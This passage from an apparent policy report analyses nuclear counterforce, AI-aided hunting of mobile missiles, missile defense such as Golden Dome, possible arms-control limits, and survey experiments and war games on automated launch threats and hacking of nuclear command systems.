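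Which side is right depends on how much damage counterforce would prevent and how much more likely it makes war. If counterforce removes a share r of the damage from a nuclear war, it lowers expected damage only if it multiplies the chance of war by less than 1/(1 − r). Preparing for a strike that would prevent 20% of the damage therefore raises expected damage if it makes war more than 1.25 times as likely, while for a strike that would prevent 90% the threshold is ten times. This makes Glaser and Fetter's case against counterforce strong when the opponent's force is large or well hidden, and weaker when it is small and exposed. They accept that damage limitation can be worth the investment when the opponent has few weapons.

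China has greatly expanded its arsenal since this debate. That mostly supports Glaser and Fetter, who predicted that China could afford to win an arms race. It also helps their opponents at the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), an American think tank that favors counterforce. NIPP (2023) points out that Russia and China were expanding their arsenals well before the United States began modernizing its own, so American restraint might not have stopped them.

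### What AI adds to the hunt

AI could help an attacker by finding launchers and submarines in enormous amounts of sensor data and by making the sensors cheaper to design and build.

*Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* (pimpale, 2026) examines the second possibility by describing a disarming strike by the United States or China in the mid-2030s. In its analysis, a surprise attack in peacetime would be the most feasible, because most launchers would be in their garrisons and many submarines in port. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast could arrive in less than ten minutes, while leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess the warning and order retaliation. Against an alerted opponent, the attacker would also need satellites to follow launchers on the road. According to the essay, AI would probably find most of these launchers, although the defender could build tunnels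 and decoys fairly quickly. Some missiles would survive in either case, so the attacker would also need far better interceptors than any that exist today.

The essay is qualitative and gives no kill probability for a launcher, so one cannot apply the arithmetic above to its conclusions. Its peacetime scenario also assumes that Russia keeps its launchers in garrison, but Glaser and Fetter wrote that Russia routinely has some in the field. A strike that depended on finding every launcher in garrison would fail if even a few were dispersed.

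AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* is similarly confident about the attacker's prospects, suggesting that AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* accepts that a large technological lead might make a disarming strike possible but doubts that an attacker could ever be certain enough of success to justify one. The 20-launcher table supports that doubt. Even with a 99.5% chance of destroying each launcher, which is better than anyone has shown to be achievable, an attacker would still have about a one-in-ten chance of missing at least one.

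Defenders adapt too. *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2020) describes mobile missiles and the systems that hunt them as evolving together. Glaser and Fetter suggest deploying hundreds of cheap jammers for every missile and fitting an identical one to the missile itself, which would give the attacker tens of thousands of signals to investigate. They also suggest covering real launchers with materials that make them look like decoys.

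A weaker state can change its launch rules in weeks, but building submarines or modifying warheads takes far longer. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that the first of America's new missile submarines, begun in 2020, should be finished in 2031, and that even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. If AI speeds up the attacker's research, a weaker state may not have time to protect itself by building new forces. Moving to launch on warning, or connecting a crude automatic system to existing sensors, would be among the fastest countermeasures available, and among the most dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) likewise warns that AI able to locate warheads and submarines would push nuclear states toward hair-trigger alert.

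Weaker states could also start to fear a disarming strike before stronger powers are able to carry one out. Press notes that even skeptics, who think AI will be as useful for deceiving sensors as for interpreting their data, concede that the people in charge of nuclear forces will feel less sure that those forces would survive.

### Four kinds of restraint

The United States cannot easily give up counterforce technology. Lieber and Press point out in the Belfer Center brief that modern conventional war depends on the same satellites and precision weapons, so the United States will keep improving them whatever it decides about nuclear targets. They conclude that restraint would limit American options and achieve little. Green and Long argue that China would assume the worst about any sensor that could be used to hunt missiles. These objections apply more to limits on what equipment can do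 than to limits on where it operates.

**Stronger powers could base fewer prompt weapons near command sites.** Prompt weapons, which can arrive within minutes, threaten leaders as well as missiles when they are based close to an opponent's capital. Soviet leaders made this complaint about NATO's Pershing II in the 1980s. The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 AND CRISIS INSTABILITY* argues that accurate weapons and better sensors have left command systems especially exposed.

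The United States would be less able to hit targets before they move if it kept such weapons farther away. Glaser and Fetter consider a launcher easy to destroy if it stays in place for more than 30 minutes after detection, so a weapon that takes two hours to arrive would miss many launchers that a faster one would hit.

Russia could use satellites to check that missile batteries and bombers had left a base on land, but it couldn't check on submarines, which can deliver warheads just as quickly. Transport aircraft could return a land-based battery within days, and a submarine could return without anyone noticing. The limit would therefore give an opponent's leaders several days of extra warning of an attack from the land base, but no extra warning of one from submarines. Washington could reduce that difference by keeping missile submarines out of waters near the opponent's coast, but the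 opponent would have little way to verify this.

**Limits on conventional missiles within a short flight time of their targets** matter more than they used to, because nuclear arms control no longer covers most of the problem. When only nuclear weapons could destroy a silo, a treaty that cut both sides' arsenals removed both targets and the weapons needed to hit them. Press points out that conventional weapons can increasingly destroy silos too. A treaty that limits only nuclear warheads therefore leaves each side with fewer missiles to protect but just as many conventional weapons that could hit them.

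Much of the loss of security would fall on allies, since the same missiles help to stop an invasion. The limits would be harder to verify than limits on a nuclear base, because one truck may be able to fire missiles of several ranges. The simplest rule to check would keep all launchers of a certain type out of an agreed zone. If the rule also banned their ammunition stores and prepared bases there, bringing the launchers back into use in the zone would take weeks or longer instead of days.

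**Not tracking missile submarines in their home waters** would protect the part of the arsenal that most states consider safest. According to Press, the United States at times trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea, and the Soviet Union often did not know how well its submarines were evading detection. A state's submarines can go from being its most secure nuclear forces to its most vulnerable without the state finding out.

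The same secrecy would undermine a pledge to keep American submarines out of the Barents Sea. Russia could prove a violation by finding one there, but if it found none, it couldn't tell whether the submarines had left or its search had missed them.

The United States would lose the chance to sink a few submarines early in a war. It would also lose the peacetime patrols it uses to learn an opponent's routes and habits and to practice following its submarines. American submarines could resume patrols within days or weeks, but the lost knowledge might take years to rebuild. In that sense, this limit would take the longest of the four to reverse completely, though the opponent could see little of it.

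The president can change targeting guidance so that planners aim at something other than nuclear forces. James Acton, in War on the Rocks, proposes targeting conventional forces and the industry that supports a war. Perkovich and Vaddi (2021), in *Proportionate Deterrence*, propose abandoning plans for preemptive strikes on Russian and Chinese nuclear forces and instead targeting what those countries would need to win a regional war.

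NIPP objects that a "minimum deterrence" posture, which threatens cities with a small force, would weaken deterrence and require enormously expensive conventional forces in its place. This is a fair objection to threatening cities, but it applies less well to Acton's plan, because he wants to avoid deliberate attacks on civilians and expects that existing war plans already include his targets. Under his plan, the United States would instead lose a prepared option for limiting damage.

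An opponent could not see the change, because guidance is secret and the weapons would stay where they were. A later president could also reverse the order in a day, although rewriting the detailed plans would take longer. Perkovich and Vaddi themselves expect Russia and China to distrust a promise not to use nuclear weapons first while the forces for a preemptive strike remain in place, and the same logic applies to new guidance. New guidance could still help indirectly, because a military with no orders to destroy silos has less reason to buy weapons designed for that purpose, and over a decade opponents would see the difference in its forces.

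### Russia's large force

The United States has little ability to limit the damage from a Russian nuclear attack, so it would lose little by limiting its counterforce against Russia. A strike that destroyed 98% of Russia's roughly 1,800 deployed warheads would leave about 36, more than three times the lower end of Glaser and Fetter's range. In practice many more would survive, because some launchers and submarines would be away from their bases and Russia might launch its silo missiles on warning. Each additional warhead also does less harm than the one before, since the most valuable targets are already gone. If a realistic strike prevented 20% of the damage, a modest rise in the chance of war would cancel the benefit.

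Russian planners might not find this reassuring. According to pimpale, a secret 1983 US government study found that the new MX missile might, under generous assumptions, destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. Planners who remember such studies, and who know that the United States once trailed Soviet submarines unnoticed, have reason to prepare for greater American capabilities than outsiders can demonstrate.

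Restraint toward Russia therefore sacrifices little, but getting Russia to notice it is difficult. New targeting guidance would give up an option that hardly works, and Moscow would need some visible sign of the change. Limits on prompt missiles in eastern Europe could provide one. They would also address the short flight times that leave Russian leaders too little time to judge a warning, and so remove one argument for letting a machine judge it. The main military drawback is that the limits would weaken NATO's conventional defense. How much would depend on how many of the missiles NATO needed to stop an invasion.

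### North Korea's small force

Kroenig's argument is strongest for North Korea. If it had 20 launchers with one warhead each, a strike that was 90% effective would leave it with only two missiles to fire, an enormous difference for the people of Seoul, Tokyo or Los Angeles. Preparing for such a strike would have to make nuclear war ten times as likely before the expected harm outweighed the benefit. If the strike were only 50% effective, making war twice as likely would be enough. Nobody outside the American and South Korean governments knows which figure is closer, so it is hard to justify confident claims that the allies should give up counterforce against North Korea or that they must keep it.

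Nuclear weapons may add less to this capability than their supporters think. Glaser and Fetter's earlier *Counterforce Revisited* (2005) found that conventional weapons could destroy most of the targets that nuclear ones could. The exceptions were targets buried at moderate depth whose location the attacker knew precisely. The United States could probably give up nuclear strikes on North Korean launchers, but keep conventional ones, while losing only a little military capability. North Korea would gain equally little, since it has as much reason to fear losing a launcher to a conventional missile as to a nuclear one.

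More North Korean launchers would also survive a strike as the arsenal grows. If each of 40 launchers has a 90% chance of being destroyed, the chance of destroying them all is 1.5%, and four survive on average. With 100 launchers, ten would survive, enough to hit ten cities. The Heritage Foundation's *North Korea* reports that the Hwasong-17, a huge road-mobile missile, may carry up to four warheads. In that case, 25 launchers would be enough for ten warheads to survive on average, provided North Korea had 100 warheads to put on them. Solid-fuel missiles, which North Korea first tested at intercontinental range in 2023, are harder to hunt because crews don't need to fuel them before firing. Lieber told Inside Science that North Korea would find countermeasures to whatever the United States developed. The allies may therefore be protecting an advantage that shrinks each year, and an offer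 to limit it would gain more in return now than later.

Buying new sensors to keep an advantage over one country could worsen relations with another. Perkovich and Vaddi warn that new American capabilities against North Korea's mobile missiles would probably make relations with China less stable, because China's missiles are on trucks too.

The four kinds of restraint look different for North Korea than for Russia. A promise not to track submarines would offer North Korea little, because its deterrent is still on land. New targeting guidance that spared the launchers would give up real protection for a change Kim could not see. It might even backfire, because a leader who still fears decapitation has more use for an automated launch system if his missiles are more likely to survive an attack.

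Keeping prompt weapons away from Kim's command sites is more promising, since it addresses the danger to Kim himself and leaves slower weapons available against launchers. The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favors military restraint, makes a related proposal that the alliance rely on defeating North Korean attacks rather than on threatening punishment, partly to ease the regime's fear for its survival in a crisis. But Pyongyang is less than 200 kilometers from South Korea, which has its own missiles and plans for preemption. Even if the United States removed all its missiles from the peninsula, a South Korean missile could still reach Kim's bunker within minutes.

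## Technical studies of missile defense and the case for limiting it

A missile defense too weak to stop a full nuclear attack might still stop the few missiles that survive a first strike, so a weaker state has to consider its opponent's interceptors and counterforce weapons together.

### What 44 interceptors can do

Only one system, Ground-based Midcourse Defense, now protects the continental United States from intercontinental missiles. It has 40 interceptors in Alaska and four in California. Each carries a kill vehicle, a small homing craft that destroys a warhead by colliding with it in space. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study by physicists and engineers, counts 11 hits in 20 tests since 1999, or 55%. The Missile Defense Agency's *FTG-12 (Flight Test Ground-Based Midcourse Defense-12)* (2023) describes what appears to be the most recent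 test, a success in December 2023 against an intermediate-range missile, which is slower than an intercontinental one.

Because a single shot is unreliable, operators would fire four or five interceptors at each target. If each shot independently misses 45% of the time, four shots stop a warhead about 96% of the time (1 − 0.45⁴). The chance of stopping all ten warheads in a ten-warhead attack is then about 66% (0.96¹⁰). Firing four interceptors at each warhead would use 40 of the 44 available.

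This example uses the 20 mobile launchers from the force calculations, each with one warhead and a 90% chance of being destroyed in a first strike. The United States fires up to four interceptors at each incoming warhead, or spreads all 44 as evenly as possible if there are more than 11 warheads.

| What the United States uses | Chance that no warhead lands |
|---|---|
| First strike alone | 12% |
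| Missile defense alone | 2% |
| Both | 92% |

The interceptors are nearly useless against a launch of all 20 missiles, but they could probably stop the two that survive on average. A weaker state that looked only at the first two rows would feel fairly safe.

These figures assume that the interceptors can tell warheads from decoys. Space has no air to slow light objects, so a metal-coated plastic balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. An attacker can release many such balloons and hide the warhead inside one of them. If two surviving missiles each release a warhead and nine convincing decoys, the defender has 20 objects to shoot at and can fire only about two interceptors at each. The chance of stopping both warheads falls from 92% to 64%. With ten missiles there would be 100 objects, more than twice the number of interceptors.

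Decoys also undermine the assumption that shots fail independently. *Ground-Based Intercept (GBI) Intercept Tests* (Lewis and Grego, 2021) records that the cooling of a kill vehicle's sensor failed in January 2000, and that another kill vehicle never separated from its rocket that July. A second interceptor might well have avoided either fault. But a decoy that fools one kill vehicle will probably fool the next three, since they have the same sensors and instructions. If all the interceptors succeed or fail together, four shots are no better than one, and the chance of stopping a warhead drops from 96% to 55%.

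The tests provide little evidence of how well the interceptors would handle realistic decoys. According to the American Physical Society, testers made their decoys much brighter or much dimmer than the target and programmed the interceptor in advance with which to expect. Every successful intercept took place with the target in bright sunlight. The Pentagon's testing office is more positive, and says the system has shown it can stop a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures. Nobody has shown publicly how good North Korea's decoys are. North Korea's planners therefore have to allow for the possibility that the interceptors will work, even though an American president can't rely on them.

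### Hitting missiles before they release their decoys

An interceptor that reaches a missile during its boost phase, while its engines are still burning, does not have to tell warheads from decoy balloons, but this phase lasts only three to five minutes. Interceptors on ships or drones near North Korea would have to chase the missile from behind. The American Physical Society found that even fast interceptors launched from drones could not reliably catch the solid-fuel Hwasong-18, whose engines burn for about 170 seconds. The older, liquid-fuel Hwasong-15 is easier to catch because it burns for 289 seconds.

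Interceptors in orbit can pass over any country, but each is within range of a given launch site only briefly. The United States would need hundreds to keep one within range at all times, and more to stop several missiles fired together. The study estimated the number required if there were no time to decide whether to fire, and if there were 30 seconds.

| Attack | No decision time | 30 seconds to decide |
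|---|---|---|
| One Hwasong-15 | 400 | 500 |
| Ten Hwasong-15s | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| One Hwasong-18 | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Ten Hwasong-18s | 16,000 | 36,000 |

Even these are minimums. They assume that every interceptor works, and they leave Alaska and parts of the northern United States undefended.

Giving a person half a minute to decide whether to fire at ten Hwasong-18s would take 20,000 more interceptors. That would create enormous pressure to let a machine decide quickly instead, even though the defense is meant to protect people from a hasty nuclear launch. The interceptors are not nuclear, but many would fly toward China, and according to the study, firing them by mistake could have very serious consequences.

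### Golden Dome's plans and price

Golden Dome is President Trump's national missile defense program. His January 2025 order called for protection against missiles from any adversary, including Russia and China. In September 2026 its director, General Michael Guetlein, described a more limited start. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that the first stage would connect existing systems by 2028 to defend against a surprise attack on American leaders or an attack by a state such as North Korea. The second stage, with newer technology, would follow by 2035. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wants an initial capability by the summer of 2028.

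That schedule looks ambitious. Twelve contractors have passed the first of four milestones for space-based interceptors, but flight tests don't begin until 2027. Novelly (2026) reports in *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says* that motor problems put a new ground-based interceptor 18 months behind. Congress has also not settled how to pay for the program in 2027, and Guetlein said in August that this dispute put the program at risk.

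Estimates of the total cost range from Guetlein's $185 billion over ten years to $3.6 trillion over 20 years, a figure from the conservative American Enterprise Institute that Wilkins (2026) cites in *There's Not Enough Money in the World for Trump's Golden Dome*. In May 2026, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system broadly matching Trump's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. PBS's *Trump's 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026) reported that the office called its design "one illustrative approach" because the Pentagon had not published its own. Guetlein says outside estimates misunderstand the plan, but the Pentagon refused to brief the budget office on it. In November, Senate appropriators called for an independent estimate.

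Most of the budget office's total is for interceptors in orbit. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* reports that 7,800 interceptors, at about $22 million each, could engage ten missiles at once, with two shots at each. They would fall out of orbit after about five years, so keeping the constellation at full strength for 20 years would take roughly 30,000 satellites and $743 billion. Cheaper rockets would save little, since launches account for less than 5% of that sum.

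At those prices, each extra missile that an opponent could fire in a single wave would require about 780 more interceptors, costing $17 billion before any replacements. That is about 850 times the cost of the missile itself, which the American Physical Society estimates at about $20 million. In *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, Lair, Lewis and Stein (2026) used a 1990 model for sizing constellations and likewise found that the United States might need several thousand to tens of thousands of interceptors. They add that Russia and China could easily field effective countermeasures.

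### Russian and Chinese objections

In a joint statement of May 2025, Russia and China accused the United States of preparing to strike their nuclear forces and then intercept a "radically weakened retaliatory strike", as quoted in Liang (2025), *China, Russia Sharpen ‘Golden Dome’ Missile Defense Critique*. Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping issued another statement in Beijing in May 2026. It called Golden Dome "an obvious threat to strategic stability" and insisted that offensive and defensive weapons be considered together, according to *Russia and China scold the United States over 'Golden Dome' plans*, a Reuters report carried by the Miami Herald. The same statement condemned the basing of missiles close to other states and preparations for strikes meant to "decapitate and disarm the enemy". Moscow and Beijing were therefore objecting to the combination of missile defense, nearby missile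 bases and preparations for a disarming strike, and limits on interceptors would address only the first.

Some of this is propaganda. Russia has its own interceptors around Moscow, and Russian officials boast that their weapons can get through any defense. But the American Physical Society points out that major weapons are slow to develop and then have to stay useful for at least a decade, so military planners project 20 years ahead and tend to assume the worst.

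One reply from supporters of Golden Dome is that a defense could stop a missile launched by accident. According to *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* (Lamb and Grego, 2026), such a missile might carry five to ten warheads. On the earlier assumptions, today's interceptors would have an 81% chance of stopping all five or a 66% chance of stopping all ten. The missile would probably release its decoys too, which would lower these odds. Still, this is the strongest case for a small defense, because stopping an accidental launch takes away nothing the opponent would want to keep.

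A defense could also complicate coercion. Russia might fire a few missiles to frighten Washington into giving up an ally, trusting that the attack was too small to provoke massive retaliation. If the defense might stop them all, Russia would have to fire more, and a larger attack is harder to present as limited. An imperfect defense could have this effect, but it would have to be much larger than the present one. Lamb and Grego, who also led the American Physical Society's study, describe a coercive strike of a dozen missiles with 60 warheads. Even without decoys, about 36 of the warheads would get past the existing 44 interceptors on average.

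Clayton Swope and Melissa Dalton of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) make a more political reply in *Does the Golden Dome Create Strategic Instability or an Opportunity*. They argue that Moscow and Beijing would oppose any strong American homeland defense, with or without interceptors in space, and were expanding their forces anyway. They say China has tripled its arsenal since 2020, and most of that growth came before Golden Dome. Raymond Wang and Lachlan MacKenzie's survey of Russian and Chinese commentary, CSIS's *Golden Dome for America*, partly supports this argument. Wang and MacKenzie expect China to treat Golden Dome as proof that its buildup was right, rather than as the reason for it.

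Canceling Golden Dome would therefore probably not make China reduce its arsenal. But the size of the defense may still matter, because a government that objects to both 44 interceptors and 7,800 may build far more missiles in response to the larger number.

### Why a defense sized for North Korea worries China and Russia

Interceptors bought to stop North Korean missiles may also be able to stop Chinese ones. The American Physical Society counted 112 Chinese mobile missiles of intercontinental range. If an American first strike destroyed 90% of them, about 11 would remain, and the United States already has enough interceptors to fire four at each. Doing so would give it a 63% chance of stopping them all, assuming no decoys and one warhead per missile. Glaser and Fetter showed that destroying 90% of China's mobile launchers would be very hard, but Chinese planners can hardly ignore the possibility.

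The United States also has interceptors at sea. It planned to have 60 ships with the Aegis missile defense system by 2023, which together could carry hundreds of the newest interceptors. In 2020 one of these interceptors destroyed an intercontinental-range target, although under favorable conditions. The ships' main purpose is to protect American forces and allies from shorter-range missiles, but China cannot tell from a ship's presence whether it is there for that or to intercept intercontinental missiles.

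Space-based interceptors make the problem worse. Satellites that keep passing over North Korea also pass over every other country at the same latitudes, including much of China. A constellation confined to lower latitudes would not threaten missiles at Russia's present launch sites, but the United States could extend it. The interceptors could also attack satellites, perhaps including those that warn of nuclear attack. A state that feared losing its warning satellites would have one more reason to act quickly in a crisis.

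Russia has less to fear from the defenses that exist now. Even if a first strike left it only 36 warheads, an extreme case, about 14 would get past the 44 interceptors. Russia worries that the defense has no fixed upper limit. In 2016 Congress struck the word "limited" from its description of the attacks that American homeland defenses should stop, and James Miller, a former Pentagon official, later warned that Russia and China had to expect many hundreds of interceptors.

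### Larger arsenals or faster launches?

In the public record, states respond to missile defense mainly with more missiles and with weapons designed to avoid interceptors. Russia has developed the Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile; Poseidon, an underwater drone; and the Sarmat, a heavy missile that carries many warheads and decoys. Wang and MacKenzie expect Russia to invest more in Burevestnik and Poseidon, and China to concentrate on a larger arsenal, hypersonic weapons and warheads that travel partly through orbit. They think both countries will intensify existing programs rather than start new ones. Their survey doesn't include automated launch among the responses, but this is only weak evidence that nobody is considering it, because governments keep their command systems secret.

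By this arithmetic, missile defense could still make a faster launch more attractive. Without US missile defense, the owner of the 20 launchers has an 88% chance of landing at least one warhead if it waits until the first strike is over and a 100% chance if it fires everything on warning, a gain of 12 percentage points. Against 44 interceptors, the chance is 8% if it waits and 98% if it fires everything on warning, a gain of 90 points.

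The nervous state in the theory section believed it faced a 2% chance of such an attack each year. If its leaders could never decide in time to fire on warning, the state would accept an added yearly risk of a mistaken launch of up to 0.24% in exchange for automation. Missile defense raises that limit to 1.8%.

Missile defense makes automated launch less useful if the machine waits for explosions before retaliating on behalf of a dead leader. Assume, as in the earlier example, that human orders get through 40% of the time and a machine's always do. Without missile defense, the machine raises the chance of landing a warhead from 35% to 88%. With missile defense, it raises the chance only from 3% to 8%, because the few surviving missiles face the same interceptors whether a person or a machine orders the launch. Missile defense does make hair-trigger automated launch more useful, and that kind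 is more likely to start a war by mistake.

A state can also escape the problem by building more launchers or decoys instead of launching faster. With 100 launchers instead of 20, ten would survive on average, and at least one warhead would land 34% of the time. With 200 launchers, at least one would land 98% of the time. Good decoys would probably cost less than the extra launchers. Russia and China can afford these alternatives and have chosen them, so missile defense is more likely to lead them to build larger arsenals and more unusual weapons than to automate launch. The risk of automation is higher for a state that can't build missiles or decoys quickly enough, which may at times be true of North Korea.

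Limits on missile defense would not remove the incentive to automate nuclear launch. The Soviet Union developed Perimeter while a treaty kept American missile defenses to almost nothing.

### What the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited

That agreement was the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to defend their whole territory against long-range missiles. Each could build two local defenses with up to 100 interceptors apiece, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site each. The treaty also banned defenses based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. Each side used its own satellites to verify compliance and promised not to interfere with the other's. A joint commission dealt with disputes.

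The treaty was supposed to prevent a cycle in which one side builds interceptors, the other adds missiles to overwhelm them, and the first builds more interceptors. It didn't stop the growth of offensive forces. Both countries deployed more than 10,000 strategic warheads during the Cold War, according to the American Physical Society, partly from fear of the other's defenses. But both were building defenses when they agreed to limit them, which gives some support to Swope and Dalton's hope that Golden Dome could lead to new talks.

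President George W. Bush withdrew from the treaty in June 2002 after giving six months' notice, saying the United States urgently needed protection from North Korea, Iran and Iraq. The next day Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. Russia's total number of warheads kept falling for years, but it worked on ways to get past interceptors. According to Wang and MacKenzie, Putin had privately promised such a response in 2000, so he was already preparing for the treaty to end.

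The withdrawal showed that a president can abandon this kind of limit legally and quickly, but that rebuilding defenses takes much longer. The United States rushed the development of its first interceptors and put them in silos in 2004, and two decades later it had 44. An opponent would therefore have years of warning before new ground-based defenses mattered, but no warning of a secret change in nuclear targeting.

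### Possible limits today

A cap on ground-based interceptors would be the closest equivalent to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. With 100, the United States could fire four at each of 25 warheads, which would be more than enough for an accidental launch. Other states could count the silos from space, but they could not easily count interceptors on ships, whose launch tubes hold several kinds of missile. Removing the ships from Asia would leave Japan and South Korea more exposed, so a ban on testing naval interceptors against intercontinental-range targets might be a better compromise.

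North Korea makes it difficult to choose a cap on interceptors. Lamb and Grego report an estimate that it may soon be able to fire 20 intercontinental missiles with several warheads each. With three warheads per missile, that would be 60 warheads, more than twice the 25 that 100 interceptors could engage at four interceptors per warhead. A cap low enough to reassure China would therefore mean accepting that North Korea can hit American cities. The United States may already have to accept that because its current interceptors perform poorly against decoys, but few presidents would want to put it in a treaty.

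Limiting missile defenses to certain sites could address the fear of decapitation more directly. A short-range defense around a capital makes it harder to kill a country's leaders in a surprise attack, while leaving most other targets open to retaliation. Russia's missile defenses already focus on protecting leaders, command posts and nuclear forces, according to an Atlantic Council report that Liang cites. The United States could tolerate such defenses in Russia and confine its own to similar places. It would give up protection for most of the country, and it would first need a suitable system. THAAD, an American system that defends areas about the size of a military base, has never been tested against an intercontinental warhead.

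Of the possible limits on missile defense, a ban on space-based interceptors would take away the least existing protection from the United States, which has no interceptors in orbit. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, has called such interceptors "extremely destabilizing". Other states would notice thousands of new satellites, but might not know whether the first few carried interceptors. A ban on testing the interceptors would be easier to agree to before flight tests begin in 2027 than afterwards. Under a ban, the United States would mainly lose the chance to destroy missiles before they release decoys. Drones carrying interceptors near North Korea could restore some of that ability against the Hwasong-15, but not against the Hwasong-18.

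Waiting would make such a ban harder to rely on. SpaceX already operates more than 10,000 Starlink satellites. A country that had tested an interceptor and could produce satellites as fast as SpaceX does might deploy a constellation of interceptors much faster than the United States built its missile silos.

Data exchange would be the easiest step, though it would not limit missile defenses. The United States could tell Russia and China how many interceptors it has, where they are and how many it plans to build over the next ten years, and invite observers to tests. Wang and MacKenzie find that Chinese analysts have filled gaps in their knowledge of Golden Dome with guesses about its layers of sensors, lasers and interceptors. Sharing these numbers would narrow those guesses. The Pentagon would have good reason to withhold details of the interceptors' speed and sensors, because they would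 help an opponent design decoys.

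## Experiments and war games on automated threats and vulnerable command systems

As far as outsiders know, no state has ever threatened an opponent with an automated launch system, so researchers have put people in imaginary crises and recorded their choices. One set of experiments tested whether an automated threat makes its targets back down. A series of war games put players in charge of nuclear weapons that an enemy could disable by hacking.

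### A Russian threat over Estonia

In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) asked British citizens and politicians to imagine a crisis in 2030. In the scenario, the war in Ukraine ended in 2025, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russian troops have invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain has promised to help defend. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces.

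In one version, Putin would make the final decision to launch. In the other, Russia's AI would make that decision, launching automatically if early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. Both versions say that British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed Putin's order, and the automated version adds that the system is on. Participants then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's line, and said whether they would support Britain helping to cross it.

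The first study, in September 2023, randomly divided 800 citizens between the two versions. The second, in February 2024, had about 1,060 citizens and used milder wording that left out the sentences about who would make the final decision, because a real automated system might allow a human override. In October 2024, 117 Members of Parliament (MPs) took part in a third study with the milder wording. Each MP read both versions in random order, which lets researchers detect smaller effects than if each MP had read only one.

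The table shows how answers changed when a machine controlled the launch instead of Putin.

| | 800 citizens | About 1,060 citizens | 117 MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant change (0.6 points higher) |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower | No significant change | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of a mistaken Russian launch | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant change (1.6 points higher) |

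In the first study, the share of citizens strongly opposed to crossing the line rose from 10.9% to 20%, but overall support stayed between 42% and 47%. In the second study, opposition also rose, but by too little to rule out chance. The nine-point change among MPs amounts to about ten people.

### Why MPs backed down without expecting an attack

In theory, an automated threat works by making its target think an attack is more likely. The first study partly supports this. In *Out of the Loop*, the earlier version of the paper by Schwartz and Horowitz, perceived credibility accounted for more than a quarter of automation's effect on citizens' willingness to cross the line. But this cannot explain the MPs' responses. They put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39% whether or not the threat was automated, yet were less willing to risk it when it was.

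Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs were less sure of their estimate for the machine, because the technology is new and nobody can bargain with a computer. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is safer to believe in God than to risk eternal damnation. Their explanation also has to assume that the MPs disliked not knowing the odds, as many people do, because someone who simply weighted each outcome by its probability would treat an uncertain estimate of 39% the same as a confident one.

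Their other explanation is that an MP who wants to back down may find it easier to justify the decision to voters by pointing to an unprecedented doomsday machine. MPs might also have expected a computer-run war to be harder to stop after the first explosion, but the survey did not ask about this. The shift could also be due to chance, since it averaged only 0.18 points on a seven-point scale.

The results among MPs in *Out of the Loop* give leaders little reason to automate. Compared with a vague warning that did not mention nuclear weapons, an explicit nuclear threat under Putin's control raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by 3.6 points, and automation added only 0.6. The explicit threat also produced 0.39 of the total 0.56-point shift toward backing down on a seven-point scale. Putin could therefore get most of the effect by making an explicit threat, without giving up control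 of his weapons.

The scenario also probably overstates how useful automation would be, because the intelligence agencies remove all doubt that the system exists. In other respects it is a demanding test, because Britain has its own nuclear weapons and a treaty commitment to Estonia, and participants knew that Putin had not carried out earlier nuclear threats.

Citizens' fear of a mistaken launch could help a coercer by persuading the target to give way, but it could also hinder the coercer, whose own country would face the same danger. The first study found no sign that automation had an added political drawback. Citizens who read the automated version were not significantly more supportive of military spending than those who read that Putin would decide.

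The experiments suggest that reassurance would not remove the coercive motive, since nobody in the scenario threatens Putin or his missiles. But the studies measured how targets respond, so they cannot show that a leader would choose automation. If leaders do automate to coerce, the useful response is to make their threats less likely to succeed. *Out of the Loop* proposes that target governments publicly commit to standing firm, although this could escalate the crisis. More recently, Schwartz and Horowitz have called for NATO to rehearse its responses in war games and for states to threaten sanctions against any country that builds an automated launch system.

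### A war game about hacking nuclear command

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used a war game with 580 players in 115 teams to examine the defensive side of the problem. The players included naval officers in Argentina and Norway, nuclear specialists at an American weapons laboratory, technologists and diplomats in California, and graduate students.

Each team of four to six people played the cabinet of "Our State", which disputes a border region with "Other State", an equally strong nuclear power. In the first scenario, Other State stirs up an uprising and claims the region. In the second, it invades and considers using nuclear weapons first. Teams wrote a plan for each scenario, and playing both took about three hours. Nobody played Other State, so every team faced the same events.

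The organizers randomly varied whether teams learned that they had a cyber exploit, a way into Other State's nuclear command system that could stop Other State from launching, and whether they learned that Other State had a similar way into theirs. The descriptions of the exploit and the vulnerability were almost identical, and both said that an attack would probably work but that nobody knew how long its effects would last. Schneider and colleagues made the exploit more powerful than a real one was likely to be, so that if it had no effect on players, the researchers could conclude that weaker exploits would have none either.

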